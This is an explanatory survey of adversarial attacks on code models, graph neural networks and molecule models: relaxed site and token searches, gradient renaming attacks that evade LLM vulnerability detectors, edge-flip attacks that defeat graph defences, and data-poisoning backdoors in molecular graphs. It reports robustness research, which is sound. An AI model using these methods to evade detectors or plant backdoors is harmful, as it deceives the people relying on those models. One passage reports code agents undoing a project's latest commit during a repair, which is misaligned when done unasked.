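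$$p_i' = (1 - z_i)\,p_i + z_i\,u_i, \qquad \sum_i z_i \le k$$

where $k$ is the largest number of sites that the search may edit. A variable that occurs several times changes everywhere at once.

The relaxation lets every $z_i$ and every entry of $u_i$ take any value from 0 to 1. If `total` has $z_i = 0.5$ and all the weight in $u_i$ is on `result`, the model receives an equal mixture of the two names' embeddings.

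Joint optimization takes a gradient step on both the token variables and the site weights. It then projects the token variables onto the simplex and applies a similar correction to keep each site weight between 0 and 1 and their total at most $k$.

This is difficult because the two sets of variables depend on each other. The gradient for $u_i$ is multiplied by $z_i$, so when a site has almost no weight, the gradient gives almost no information about which token would work there. The gradient for $z_i$ depends on the current token, so a good site can look useless while it holds a poor token. Srikant and colleagues found that joint optimization tended to get stuck. They instead used alternating optimization, which updates the sites with the tokens fixed, then the tokens with the sites fixed.

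The loss was so jagged that its slope at one point was a poor guide to the surrounding area, so they also smoothed it by averaging the loss over ten randomly shifted copies of the variables. In practice they shifted only the token variables, which had the most effect.

The method treats the final weights as probabilities and samples sites and tokens from them to produce a real program. Srikant and colleagues measured success on the resulting programs but did not report how much the sampling raised the loss.

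### How much the choice of site added

Srikant and colleagues tested a small neural network that predicts a function's name from its body. The network maps one sequence of tokens to another and was trained separately on Python and Java code. They used about 2,800 Python programs and 2,300 Java programs for which the model had predicted the function name perfectly. They allowed six kinds of edit: renaming local variables, renaming parameters, renaming object fields, rewriting true/false values, inserting print statements and adding dead code (code that has no effect).

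The success rate in the table is the percentage of correctly predicted name tokens that became wrong. If one token of a three-token name changes, that counts as one success out of three, so the rate is not the percentage of functions that the model misnamed.

| Success rate (%) | Python, 1 site | Python, 5 sites | Java, 1 site | Java, 5 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sites, random tokens | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
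| Random sites, optimized tokens | 19.9 | 37.5 | 22.9 | 33.2 |
| Joint optimization | 23.3 | 42.0 | 23.3 | 33.7 |
| Alternating optimization | 23.2 | 43.5 | 26.0 | 33.4 |
| Joint, with smoothing | 24.0 | 48.7 | 26.7 | 38.3 |
| Alternating, with smoothing | 30.3 | 51.7 | 29.1 | 40.5 |

The second row is the main baseline, an earlier method by Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The unsmoothed methods choose tokens the same way as the baseline, so their lead over it comes from choosing better sites. Better sites added 3 to 6 points in Python. In Java, they added at most 3 points, and less than one point with five sites, possibly because five random sites in a short function often include a good one.

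Smoothing usually raised the success rate more than choosing the sites did. With alternating optimization, smoothing added 7 to 8 percentage points in Python and 3 to 7 in Java. The 52% improvement over the baseline in the paper's abstract is the relative increase in success rate from 19.9% to 30.3% in Python with one site. Only about a third of that gain came from the choice of site.

The smoothed methods also used more compute, since each step averages ten copies. Srikant and colleagues report that extra iterations did not help the baseline. A fairer test would have let the baseline try several random sites and keep the best result.

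The zeros in the first row are surprising because random edits caused some errors in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' tests on a similar model. The zeros may be due to how this experiment made its random edits.

### Renaming by gradient, and sequences of edits

*Adversarial Examples for Models of Code* (Yefet, Alon and Yahav, 2019) presents DAMP, a method that renames one variable in a program to change a model's answer. DAMP uses the gradient to rank new names, much as HotFlip does for characters. It then runs the model on the renamed program and repeats if the answer has not changed. It can also add one unused variable and optimize its name.

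By renaming one variable, DAMP changed 94.0% of the correct answers of code2vec, a model that names Java functions. Random names changed 65.9% with the same number of tries, so this model was fragile even without a search. DAMP's gradient made more difference on a graph-based model that picks the variable that fills a gap in C# code, where DAMP succeeded on 42.0% of the examples and random character changes succeeded on 3.8%.

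Forcing a particular wrong answer was harder. Across ten target names, DAMP's success rate on code2vec ranged from 17% to 90%. For four of the ten, Yefet and colleagues did better without gradients, by counting which variable names appeared most often with the target in the training data.

Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues (2020), in *Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code*, allowed sequences of edits of eight kinds, including wrapping code in an error handler and unrolling a loop. Their search first applies the edits with placeholders for any new names. It then uses the gradient to choose the names and keeps the version with the highest loss on the correct answer. For a single edit, it can try all eight kinds. There are 32,768 possible sequences of five edits, so it tries only a random sample.

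On one Java dataset, a single edit lowered the model's F1 score (how well the predicted name tokens match the correct ones, out of 100) from 32.3 to 17.2. Five edits lowered it to 9.8. On another Java dataset, adding an error handler lowered the score by 9.4 points with a name chosen by gradient and by 2.5 points with a random name. Unrolling a loop, which introduces no new name, had no effect by itself.

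| Method | How it chooses the site | How it chooses the token | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yefet and colleagues | Works on one given variable, or adds one at the end | Gradient | Combinations of edits; changes of structure |
| Ramakrishnan and colleagues | At random | Gradient | The best site, except by luck; most long sequences |
| Srikant and colleagues | Relaxation and gradient | Relaxation and gradient | Edits that do not amount to choosing a token at a fixed site, such as reordering statements |

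None of these methods is guaranteed to find the worst case. Ramakrishnan and colleagues proved that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard in general, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

Optimizing the site did not become standard practice, even among the researchers who introduced it. In *CLAWSAT* (Jia, Srikant and colleagues, 2022), they used similar edits to train code models to be accurate and robust, but picked the sites at random.

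### Black-box search and random edits in 2026

The models in those experiments were tiny by current standards, so their success rates no longer indicate how fragile code models are. *Detecting LLM-generated Code with Subtle Modification by Adversarial Training* (2025) points out that companies now offer many of the leading models only as online services, which rules out computing gradients on them.

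Many black-box searches, which use only a model's outputs, concentrate on renaming. *XOXO* (2025) justifies this choice by arguing that names offer more possibilities than changes to control flow and that a tester can change them one at a time. Strike, the tool introduced in *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), also changes the program's structure. It uses a language model to rewrite small blocks of the program by adding dead code, changing the form of a loop or condition, or reordering independent statements. It discards rewrites with syntax errors, tries the rest on the target model, and then renames variables one at a time, choosing the best-scoring name at each step.

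Strike had the highest success rate in every test, although the targets were again small, older models. It succeeded on 35.5% of the examples against models that decide whether two pieces of code do the same thing, compared with 24.6% for the best earlier method.

Strike's other results are harder to interpret. It changed 98.5% of correct answers about whether code contains a security flaw, but the models were right only about 64% of the time before the attack, and guessing would be right about half the time. When the task was to describe code in words, Strike succeeded 73.5% of the time, but an attack counts as successful if the new description shares no four-word sequence with the reference, which can also be true of an accurate description in different words.

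Gradients still help when testers have the model's weights. Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026), in *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, found that gradient-guided edits misled large models that check code for security flaws far more often than random edits did (91.5% against 13.2% in one comparison). GPT-5-mini was the most resistant of six models. None of these evaluations compares a gradient method with a strong black-box search on the same large model at equal compute, so they do not show which is better.

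Other recent evaluations do not search. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) gave 14 models short Python functions and asked what each function would return for a given input. They then replaced all the names with random common ones, or made other edits such as swapping the two branches of a condition.

| Correct answers (%) | Original | Random names | Other edits |
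|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2 | 93.9 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.8 |

The eleven smaller open models started much lower and lost at most 11 points, while GPT-5.2 lost more than 20. This larger drop may not reflect extreme sensitivity to names, because GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell to about 76% when Spiess and colleagues left the functions and inputs alone and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. The 99% may instead be the unusual figure, perhaps because the model had seen this public benchmark in its original form during training.

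Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, tested agents that fix reported problems in real software projects. They combined four models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with two agent programs and two sets of tasks, giving 16 set-ups. For each of 54 tasks, an agent made 20 attempts on the original project and one on each of 20 randomly edited versions.

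The success rate fell in 13 of the 16 set-ups, but the drop was statistically significant in only six. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5, and three tasks accounted for about two thirds of it. The same model lost only 1.8 points with the same agent program on the other set of tasks. *SoK* (2025), a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, also found that robustness varied widely between models and that models with higher ordinary accuracy were not consistently more robust.

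These drops are averages over random edits, not worst cases. A search that used the agent's results to choose edits could find versions on which the agent does worse, but it would require many agent runs. Mahmud and colleagues needed 17,280 runs just to measure the averages.

### Are the edited programs equivalent?

No general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave the same, so testers rely on edits that ought to be safe. Even renaming can break a program. If another part of the project calls the tax function as `add_tax(price=100)`, renaming `price` inside the function breaks that call. Srikant and colleagues rename object fields, which works only if the tester can change the class that defines them. Inserting a print statement changes what appears on the screen, though not the returned value. Without print statements, the success rate of Srikant and colleagues' best method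 with one site in Python fell from 30.3% to 26.5%.

Large projects contain more cases where a seemingly safe edit changes what the program does. Mahmud and colleagues note that swapping `a + b` to `b + a` is harmless for numbers but not for text, and that some programs inspect their own variable names while running. Such cases are rare, but one project can contain thousands of edits, so some may still change its behaviour.

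They therefore applied each of their 14 kinds of edit wherever possible in three projects and ran about 43,000 tests, all of which gave the same result as before. They also ran each task's own tests on every edited version before giving it to an agent. This is the strongest check in any of these studies, although tests can miss changes in behaviour they do not cover. Spiess and colleagues confirmed that each edited function gave the same output on the original input, which was enough for their question. Duan and colleagues ran the edited programs for only one of their three tasks. Sun and colleagues checked whether a subset of their programs still compiled, and about 9% of the renamed ones did not.

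An edit that preserves what a program does can also change the best answer to a question about it. A function's output does not depend on its variable names, so a model that predicts the wrong output after a renaming has made an error. But names help people work out what a function is for. If the variables in a sorting function had names that suggest searching, a programmer might also choose a worse name for the function. Some of the changed predictions counted as successes on naming tasks may therefore be reasonable responses to misleading evidence.

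### Would a programmer write them?

Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that a change to code is never invisible, while a small change to an image can be. The names that a gradient finds often look out of place, and Sun and colleagues describe their own optimized names as often unnatural. Yefet and colleagues tested a simple defence that hides the variable whose embedding is furthest from the average of the other names and values in the function, if it is far enough away. This cut DAMP's success rate from 94% to about 26% and reduced accuracy on unedited programs by only about 2%.

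Strike is meant to avoid this problem by using a language model to suggest edits that a developer might make. Duan and colleagues report that human judges found the results natural in context, and that the original and edited code were about 97% similar on average. However, they calculated that similarity from the internal representations of CodeBERT, one of the models they used Strike to fool. For ordinary text, such automatic scores had ranked attacks in almost the opposite order to human judgements.

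Random edits can look odd too. In Mahmud and colleagues' experiment, when some kinds of edit covered too many files, agents often noticed the strange code and restored the original project, so the researchers limited those edits to about ten files at a time. Even then, one agent found in the project's history that the latest change had introduced the odd code, and undid that change before starting the repair.

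## Graph models and the relaxation of edges

Adding or removing an edge in a citation or friendship network always leaves a valid graph, whereas editing a program may stop it from working. Each pair of nodes is also just a yes-or-no choice, while a position in a text can hold any of tens of thousands of tokens. Researchers were using PGD on graphs by 2019, five years before the version for prompts appeared.

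A graph neural network starts with a list of features for each node and repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours. It then uses the results to label each node or the whole graph. In the usual test, the nodes are scientific papers, the edges are citations, and the model predicts each paper's subject from its words and its neighbours. The standard model is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which takes a weighted average of the features of a node and its neighbours.

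Suppose each paper in a citation graph has a number, and a model predicts "biology" for a paper if the average over that paper and its neighbours is positive. If a paper and its only neighbour both have the value 1, the average is 1. Adding a citation to a paper with the value −3 lowers the average to −1/3 and changes the prediction.

We call adding a missing edge or removing an existing one a flip. The search may make at most Δ flips:

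$$\min_{s \in \{0,1\}^n} \ \ell(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i s_i \le \Delta$$

Here $s_i$ is 1 if the search flips pair $i$, and $n$ is the number of pairs. The loss $\ell$ can cover one node or all the test nodes together. Cora, a small citation network that many of these tests use, has 2,708 nodes and so about 3.7 million pairs.

### From fractional flips to a real graph

*Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) lets every flip value $s_i$ range from 0 to 1. A flip value of 0.3 gives a missing edge a weight of 0.3 in the model's input and lowers an existing edge's weight to 0.7.

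After each gradient step, the search projects the values $a_i$ back onto the budget:

$$s_i = \min\big(\max(a_i - \mu,\ 0),\ 1\big)$$

If the values fit the budget once they are cut off at 0 and 1, μ is zero. Otherwise μ is the number that makes the total exactly Δ. Suppose the budget is 2 and a gradient step leaves four flips with values of 1.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Subtracting 0.2 from each gives 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to 2.

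The search then treats these values as probabilities and draws discrete graphs from them, deciding each flip independently. The average number of flips is 2, but 23.0% of the graphs have exactly three and 3.2% have all four, so about 26% exceed the budget. Another 27% have fewer than two flips and leave some of the budget unused.

Xu and colleagues draw 20 graphs, reject any that exceed the budget, and keep the one on which the model makes the most errors. In the example, about 15 of the 20 would be within the budget. The most likely graph, with only the 0.9 and 0.6 flips, comes up in 30% of draws, so it would almost certainly be among them. With a budget of hundreds of flips spread over many uncertain values, the share of rejected graphs approaches one half, but the chance of rejecting all 20 is still only about one in a million.

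### Relaxed and greedy searches

Xu and colleagues tested the method on a GCN and two citation networks, with a budget of 5% of the existing edges. The main baseline was a greedy search, which uses the gradient to pick flips one at a time. They also tried Meta-Self, an attack designed for models that train on the altered graph, and DICE, a simple rule that removes edges within a class and adds edges between classes.

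| Papers misclassified (%) | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| Original graph | 18.2 | 28.9 |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 |
| Meta-Self | 22.7 | 31.2 |
| Greedy search | 25.2 | 34.6 |
| Relaxation, cross-entropy loss | 28.0 | 36.0 |
| Relaxation, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 |

On Cora, the relaxation added 9.8 points of error, compared with 7.0 for the greedy search. When the model could retrain during the attack, a modified relaxation beat Meta-Self by about one point on Cora and tied with it on Citeseer.

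Later results suggest that the lead over greedy search depended on the loss. With cross-entropy, the search's objective is to lower $\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to a paper's correct label. Lowering $p$ from 0.10 to 0.01 on a paper the model already gets wrong reduces $\log p$ by 2.3 but adds no error. With two labels, lowering $p$ from 0.55 to 0.45 on another paper adds an error but reduces $\log p$ by only 0.2. The search can therefore waste much of its budget on papers the model already misclassifies.

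In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared several losses on a GCN with 82.7% accuracy on a version of Cora, using a budget of 10% of the edges.

| Accuracy after the attack (%) | Cross-entropy loss | Best loss for that search |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 73.6 | 64.1 |
| Relaxation (PGD) | 72.0 | 66.2 |

The relaxation was slightly stronger than the greedy search when both used cross-entropy, as Xu and colleagues had also found, but slightly weaker when each used its best loss. Changing the loss made several times more difference than changing the search, so anyone comparing them needs to choose the loss for each search separately.

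The best loss for the greedy search simply ignores papers that the model already misclassifies. It hardly helps PGD, and the reason lies in the projection. Once a paper is misclassified, the flips responsible for the error stop receiving any gradient from it, but the projection keeps subtracting μ from their values. They shrink until the model gets the paper right again, and the cycle repeats. PGD works better with

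$$\tanh\big(z_y - \max_{c \ne y} z_c\big)$$

where $z_y$ is the model's score for the correct label and the other term is its highest score for a wrong one. This loss changes fastest near the point where the prediction switches, and it still gives some gradient just beyond that point. It levels off for papers that the model gets badly wrong, so the search gains little by making them worse.

### A changing block of edges

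The relaxation needs a gradient for every pair of nodes, including pairs with no edge, because the best flip may add an edge. Doubling the number of nodes roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Geisler and colleagues compare the memory needed to store a full node-by-node matrix, with one number per entry, to that needed for a list of the existing edges.

| Graph | Nodes | Full table | Existing edges only |
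|---|---|---|---|
| Cora ML | 2,800 | 36 MB | 0.17 MB |
| PubMed | 19,700 | 1.6 GB | 1.8 MB |
| Computer-science papers | 169,300 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2.4 million | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111 million | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack has to store several such tables. On PubMed it already needs about 20 GB, more than many graphics cards have.

The budget allows few flips, so nearly all the values in the full table end at zero and the search doesn't need to store them. Their method, PR-BCD, picks a random block of pairs, takes a gradient step on those alone, and then applies the usual projection. It then replaces the pairs whose values are zero with new random pairs. If more than half the block still has positive values, it also drops the pairs with the lowest values so that it can replace half the block. After a set number of steps, it stops replacing pairs and refines the values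 it has.

The memory this adds depends on the size of the block, not on the number of possible pairs. The search may never cover most of these pairs. If a block held a million pairs and the search replaced half of them at each of 500 steps, it would cover about 250 million pairs, less than 2% of the 14 billion in the network of computer-science papers.

On small graphs, this seems to weaken the attack very little. PR-BCD reduced the GCN's accuracy to 64.5% in the test above, compared with 66.2% for PGD on all pairs, and its results were similar over a wide range of block sizes. Presumably many different flips do similar damage, so a random sample contains enough effective ones. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, although running the search for longer partly made up for a small block.

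Training a model on the computer-science network and attacking it took less than two minutes in total. On the Products graph, flipping about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly what a model achieves when it ignores the edges. Geisler and colleagues also attacked single nodes in Papers100M, using a model built for very large graphs. With a budget of a quarter of the node's edges, they succeeded about 90% of the time, using 11 GB of memory. They estimate that earlier methods would have needed about an exabyte, or a billion gigabytes.

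### Defences that had looked robust

Xu and colleagues also used their attack for adversarial training. On Cora, this reduced the misclassification rate under attack from 28.0% to 22.0% without lowering accuracy on the original graph. But when they doubled the attack's budget without retraining, the rate was 32.1%, compared with 32.7% for a model without adversarial training.

Other defences filter out suspicious edges or change how the model combines neighbours. Their inventors usually tested them with edge flips found on an undefended GCN, so the flips were not chosen to evade the defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 defences, picked seven popular ones before running any experiments, and adapted the attacks to each. They also tuned the defences for robustness, so that poor settings would not make them look weaker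 than they were.

One of the seven, SVD-GCN, replaces the graph's table of edges with a simplified approximation that erases many flips. The gradient through this step is very unstable. Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the step with a simple estimate of how much of each flip would survive, ran the search on this substitute, and tested the resulting graph on the unmodified defence. With a budget of 2% of the edges, the attack reduced SVD-GCN's accuracy on Cora ML to below 24%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop. An attack on another defence, which deletes edges between papers with few words in common, took half an hour.

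Across the seven defences, the adapted attacks lowered measured robustness by 40% on average. The measure was the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget. For attacks on all nodes together, the area included only accuracy above that of a model that ignores edges. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the rest made little difference.

PGD on the relaxed edges usually did best at lowering a trained model's accuracy over the whole test set. For single nodes, the best method was usually a greedy search that tried every possible flip at each step and kept the one that helped most. This search needs no gradient, and a node in Cora ML has only about 2,800 possible edges, so trying them all takes little compute.

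Hou, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation*, tested existing defences against adapted attacks on single nodes. Only three clearly beat an undefended GCN. All three limit the influence of neighbours with unusual features. As the attack budget grew, even these became less accurate than a model that ignores edges. Hou and colleagues explain that each hostile edge still pulls the node's average slightly in the wrong direction, and these small errors add up.

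### Other losses, and the danger of early rounding

Fractional flips also work with losses that don't measure misclassification. In *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire*, Li, Geisler and colleagues (2024) searched for flips that keep a model's prediction the same but change a separate tool's explanation of it. They found that small changes to the graph could produce very different explanations, and that flips optimized against one explanation tool also worked on several others.

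Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced Prob-PGD, which uses no labels. It searches for the edge flips that cause the largest expected change in the model's internal representation of the nodes. Flips can reinforce each other when they share a node. For example, in a model that sums the features of each node's neighbours, where every node's feature has an average square of 1, adding two edges with no node in common gives an expected squared change of 4. If both edges instead join the same node to two others whose features have an average product of 0.8, the expected squared change is 5.6.

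On MUTAG, a set of small molecular graphs, flipping 5% of the edges with Prob-PGD reduced a GCN's accuracy from 70.0% to 42.9%, while random flips did not reduce it. On GIN, another model, random flips reduced accuracy more than Prob-PGD did, even though Prob-PGD changed the internal representation over three times as much. On Cora, 1,000 flips, nearly a fifth of the number of edges, reduced the GCN's accuracy only from 80.1% to 77.9%, whereas Xu and colleagues' attack reduced accuracy by about ten points with a much smaller budget. Searching for the largest internal change is therefore a poor way to find the worst case for a tester who cares about the labels.

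*Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses relaxed edges to study models that have to forget deleted users. Its search chooses the features and edges of new nodes so that the model works normally until it processes a request to delete those nodes. With one unlearning method, accuracy on Citeseer fell from 73.8% to 20.7% after the deletion.

Rounding edges to 0 or 1 at every step can erase progress. If a gradient step raises an edge from 0 to 0.2, for example, rounding returns it to 0. PEZ avoids the same problem by keeping a continuous copy of its prompt. The 2026 method lets small changes accumulate and rounds only at the end, by keeping each new node's highest-valued edges.

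The paper illustrates its warning with this example but includes no experiment that measures the harm. It also describes rounding at every step as standard for PGD, but Xu and colleagues' version keeps fractional values until the final sampling. Keeping only the highest values guarantees that the result meets the budget, but it yields just one graph, while sampling gives the tester 20 to compare.

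### Why edges may suit relaxation better than tokens

Graph models can often handle fractional edges sensibly. A GCN already multiplies each neighbour's features by a weight, so an edge of weight 0.5 is a weaker connection. A mixture of two tokens has no such ordinary meaning for a language model.

Sampling also worsens the result less if the loss is close to linear in each flip. If the loss is exactly linear in each flip when the others stay fixed, the sampled graphs have the same average loss as the fractional graph, because the search samples each flip independently. At least one of the possible graphs must then be as good as the fractional one, although it may exceed the budget.

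Real models only approximate this. In the example at the start of this section, giving the new citation a weight of 0.5 makes the paper's average (1 + 1 − 1.5) / 2.5 = 0.2. In a real graph, the average is 1 if the citation is left out and −1/3 if it is included. If each happens half the time, the mean is 0.33. The fractional graph is therefore only slightly misleading, unlike the even mixture of two tokens in the earlier example with a loss of $z^2$.

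A discretization gap can still appear on graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues name this gap and memory use as the two main drawbacks of PGD, and Geisler and colleagues advise testers to monitor the gap. The greedy search also did slightly better than relaxation on the GCN, which suggests that yes-or-no choices alone don't make relaxation the better method.

### Graph transformers

Some newer models do not accept weighted edges. In a graph transformer, every node can use information from every other node, so the model needs another way to take account of the edges. Graphormer, for example, looks up a learned vector for each node's number of neighbours and a learned value for the number of steps between each pair of nodes. The vectors exist only for whole numbers of neighbours, so there is none for a node whose edge weights add up to 3.4.

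*Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (Foth, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) presents relaxed versions of five graph transformers. Each version must give the same answers as the original on every real graph, change continuously between real graphs, and not take much more memory or time. For a node with 3.4 neighbours, the relaxed Graphormer adds 60% of the vector for three neighbours to 40% of the vector for four.

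Distances are harder to relax. The relaxed model gives an edge of weight $w$ a length of $1/w$, so that unlikely edges hardly affect the shortest paths. Suppose two nodes are two steps apart and the search tries adding an edge between them. At a weight of 0.2, the new edge has length 5, and the shortest path between the nodes still has length 2. The distance stays at 2 until the weight exceeds 0.5, so below that point its gradient with respect to the weight is zero. The neighbour counts still provide a gradient, but it does not reflect the benefit of a shorter path.

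Even so, on two sets of graphs that show how news stories spread, the attacks could halve a model's accuracy by adding new nodes while changing only 2% of the edges. Some graph transformers were more fragile than older graph models, though adversarial training with the same attacks made them substantially more robust.

Relaxation can therefore work on models that do not accept weighted edges, but each component that blocks the gradient needs a well-designed substitute. Even if the substitute matches the original component on real graphs, its gradient may not point towards the best real graph. If an attack on such a model fails, the substitute may be the cause.

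### How far an attack is from the worst case

The accuracy that remains after an attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. Certificates give a lower bound, because a certificate is a proof that no allowed set of flips can change a prediction. If an attack reduces accuracy to 65% and certificates guarantee that 40% of the nodes stay correct, the worst case lies between those figures. Mujkanovic and colleagues tightened the upper bound considerably with adapted attacks, but they caution that the true worst case could still be lower.

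Trying every possibility gives the exact answer but is feasible only for very small budgets. If a search may change only the edges of one target node in Cora, there are 2,707 single flips and about 3.7 million pairs, which a fast model could evaluate, but 3.3 billion sets of three. If the search may flip edges anywhere in the graph, there are nearly seven trillion pairs.

In 2021 Geisler and colleagues suggested using certificates to measure how far their attacks fell short of the worst case, but they doubted that existing methods could handle graphs as large as theirs. They thought that even sparse smoothing, one of the more efficient methods, might be too slow. Sparse smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes a majority vote. Its guarantee applies only to that vote, so it would not show how close an attack on the original model came to the worst case.

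## Molecule models and the demand for chemical validity

Many small changes to a molecule produce something that cannot exist, whereas a citation graph is still a valid graph after any edge flip. Models that predict a molecule's properties, such as solubility, usually take as input either a string or a graph with atoms as nodes and bonds as edges. In SMILES, the most common string notation, ethanol is `CCO`, which stands for two carbon atoms and an oxygen atom in a row. SMILES leaves out most hydrogen atoms because they can be inferred from the rest. The signs `=` and `#` mark double and triple bonds, and a pair of matching digits marks two atoms that join to close a ring.

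An atom's valence is the number of bonds it forms, counting a double bond as two and a triple bond as three. In carbon dioxide, `O=C=O`, the carbon atom has its usual valence of four, so changing one double bond to a triple bond would give it an impossible valence of five. If a graph lists every hydrogen atom, nearly all atoms in an ordinary molecule have the right valence, so changing any one bond leaves the atoms at both ends with too many or too few bonds. Chemistry software often repairs this by adding or removing hydrogen atoms, but it cannot when a carbon atom gains a bond and has no hydrogen to remove.

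A string can also break the rules of the notation. *Deep Molecular Dreaming* (Shen, Krenn and colleagues, 2020) describes a search that moves from `CCCC1CCC1CC`, which contains a ring, to a plain chain of carbon atoms. If the search removes one of the two 1s before the other, the ring never closes and the string does not represent a molecule.

### Backdoors under a chemistry check

*Rethinking Molecular Graph Backdoors under Chemistry-aware Admission* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, June 2026) tests how such rules affect backdoors. The trigger is a group of atoms, and the attacker plants it by adding molecules that contain it to the training data, all with the same chosen label. Earlier studies often treated the trigger as an edit to an abstract graph and fed the edited graph straight to the model, but in practice chemistry software reads and checks each record first.

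ChemGuard, the check in this study, admits a record only if the software accepts its string as a valid molecule and the graph rebuilt from that string matches the submitted graph. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to the training data and the test molecules, and counted every rejected test molecule as a failed attack. They tried four existing graph attacks, each altering 10% of the training records. To be fair to these attacks, they added a step that tried to make each edit valid, for example by attaching the trigger to an atom that could take another bond.

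The main tests used four public datasets, and the table covers two of them, BBBP and BACE. BBBP has 2,039 molecules labelled by whether they pass from the blood into the brain, and BACE has 1,513 labelled by whether they block a certain enzyme. The model was a small GCN.

| Attack | BBBP success, before → after check (%) | BBBP records admitted (%) | BACE success, before → after check (%) | BACE records admitted (%) |
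|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 73.2 → 54.5 | 8.1 | 48.0 → 27.5 | 15.2 |
| Motif-Backdoor | 72.2 → 46.3 | 11.2 | 82.7 → 13.4 | 17.4 |
| UGBA | 60.7 → 47.8 | 13.2 | 67.2 → 15.4 | 10.3 |
| DPGBA | 69.2 → 52.9 | 10.1 | 55.7 → 16.5 | 10.9 |

The check rejected most of the altered training records. If the attacker alters a share $\alpha$ of the records and the check admits a share $q$ of those, along with all the clean ones, the altered share of the final training set is

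$$\frac{\alpha q}{1 - \alpha + \alpha q}$$

With $\alpha$ and $q$ both at 10%, the share admitted is only 1.1%. It also varied widely between the five runs, with a standard deviation often larger than the mean.

On BACE, the attacks may have stopped working. The GCN misclassified about 28% of ordinary BACE molecules without any attack, so success rates of 13% to 27% could consist mostly of mistakes it would have made anyway. The check also lowered success rates on two larger datasets. On the one with about 438,000 molecules, the four attacks succeeded 87% to 100% of the time before the check and 50% to 67% after it.

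The check also protected GROVER, a large graph transformer pretrained on unlabelled molecules, about as well as the GCN. On BACE, UGBA's success rate against GROVER fell from 67.4% to 15.4%. But the check did much less against some attacks on four other types of graph network. After the check, UGBA still succeeded on 93% to 96% of the BACE molecules, compared with 15.4% for the GCN, and Motif-Backdoor succeeded on 81% to 87% of the BBBP molecules, compared with 46.3% for the GCN. An attack can succeed only on a test molecule that passes the check, so at least 93% of UGBA's altered test molecules must have passed in those runs. Why so many passed is unclear, since only about a tenth of the altered training records did. If a similar share passed in the GCN test, rejection at test time cannot explain the GCN's low rate. The GCN probably failed to learn the trigger from the few training records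 that passed, while the other four networks did learn it. The older success rates were therefore inflated for some models, including GROVER, but the results do not show that a chemistry check stops these attacks in general.

Nguyen and colleagues also found that an attack limited to valid molecules still worked, with success rates of 69.4% on BBBP and 98.9% on BACE. It relied on discrete search because the software's validity checks have no gradient. All its records necessarily passed the checks, because the search discarded invalid candidates before submitting anything, whereas rejected records counted against the older attacks.

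### Relaxed attacks without a validity rule

Many attacks on molecule models still have no such check. Zhang, Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Robust Graph Fine-Tuning with Adversarial Graph Prompting*, took a graph network pretrained on two million unlabelled molecules, fine-tuned it on seven datasets, and attacked it in three ways. The first attack changed the numbers that describe each atom, and the second changed the bonds using the relaxed edge attack from citation graphs. The third changed both at once by taking a joint gradient step.

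They measured performance by ROC-AUC, the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a negative one. Guessing gives 50%. For a fully fine-tuned model, the average over the seven datasets was 71.9% on the original molecules, 62.7% after changes to the atoms, 64.4% after changes to the bonds, and 57.4% after both. With their fine-tuning method, which trains on such attacks, the average was 72.4% under the bond attack and 68.9% under the combined one.

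The attack limited only how far each atom's numerical features could move and how many bonds could change, so the altered graphs did not have to be valid molecules. It sampled its bond changes at the end, which left each bond either present or absent. It never turned the altered atoms back into real elements, so the atom attack resembles an embedding-space attack on a language model.

The limit on bond changes was also very loose, at 40% of the number of bonds in the molecule. An average BACE molecule has 34 atoms and about 37 bonds, so the attack could change around 15 of them. Most of the 561 pairs of atoms have no bond, and a search that adds bonds without regard to valence will soon give some atom too many bonds. Zhang and colleagues present the work partly as protection against corrupted data, and invalid graphs are reasonable test cases for that purpose, but the results are weak evidence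 about how the model would do on the worst real molecule.

### Relaxations that keep the chemistry valid

A search can avoid invalid results by using SELFIES, an alternative to SMILES in which every string of symbols represents a valid molecule. Shen and colleagues used it for PASITHEA, which optimizes relaxed strings. They trained a small neural network to predict logP, which measures how much more readily a substance dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. They then fixed the network's weights and used gradient descent to change the one-hot vectors of the input string. Picking a symbol at each position gives a valid molecule, whatever mixture of symbols the search reaches.

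The search worked only after they added noise to the one-hot vectors, replacing each 0 with a random number between 0 and an upper limit that was typically between 0.5 and 0.9. With a much lower limit, the search could no longer change the molecules' logP as intended.

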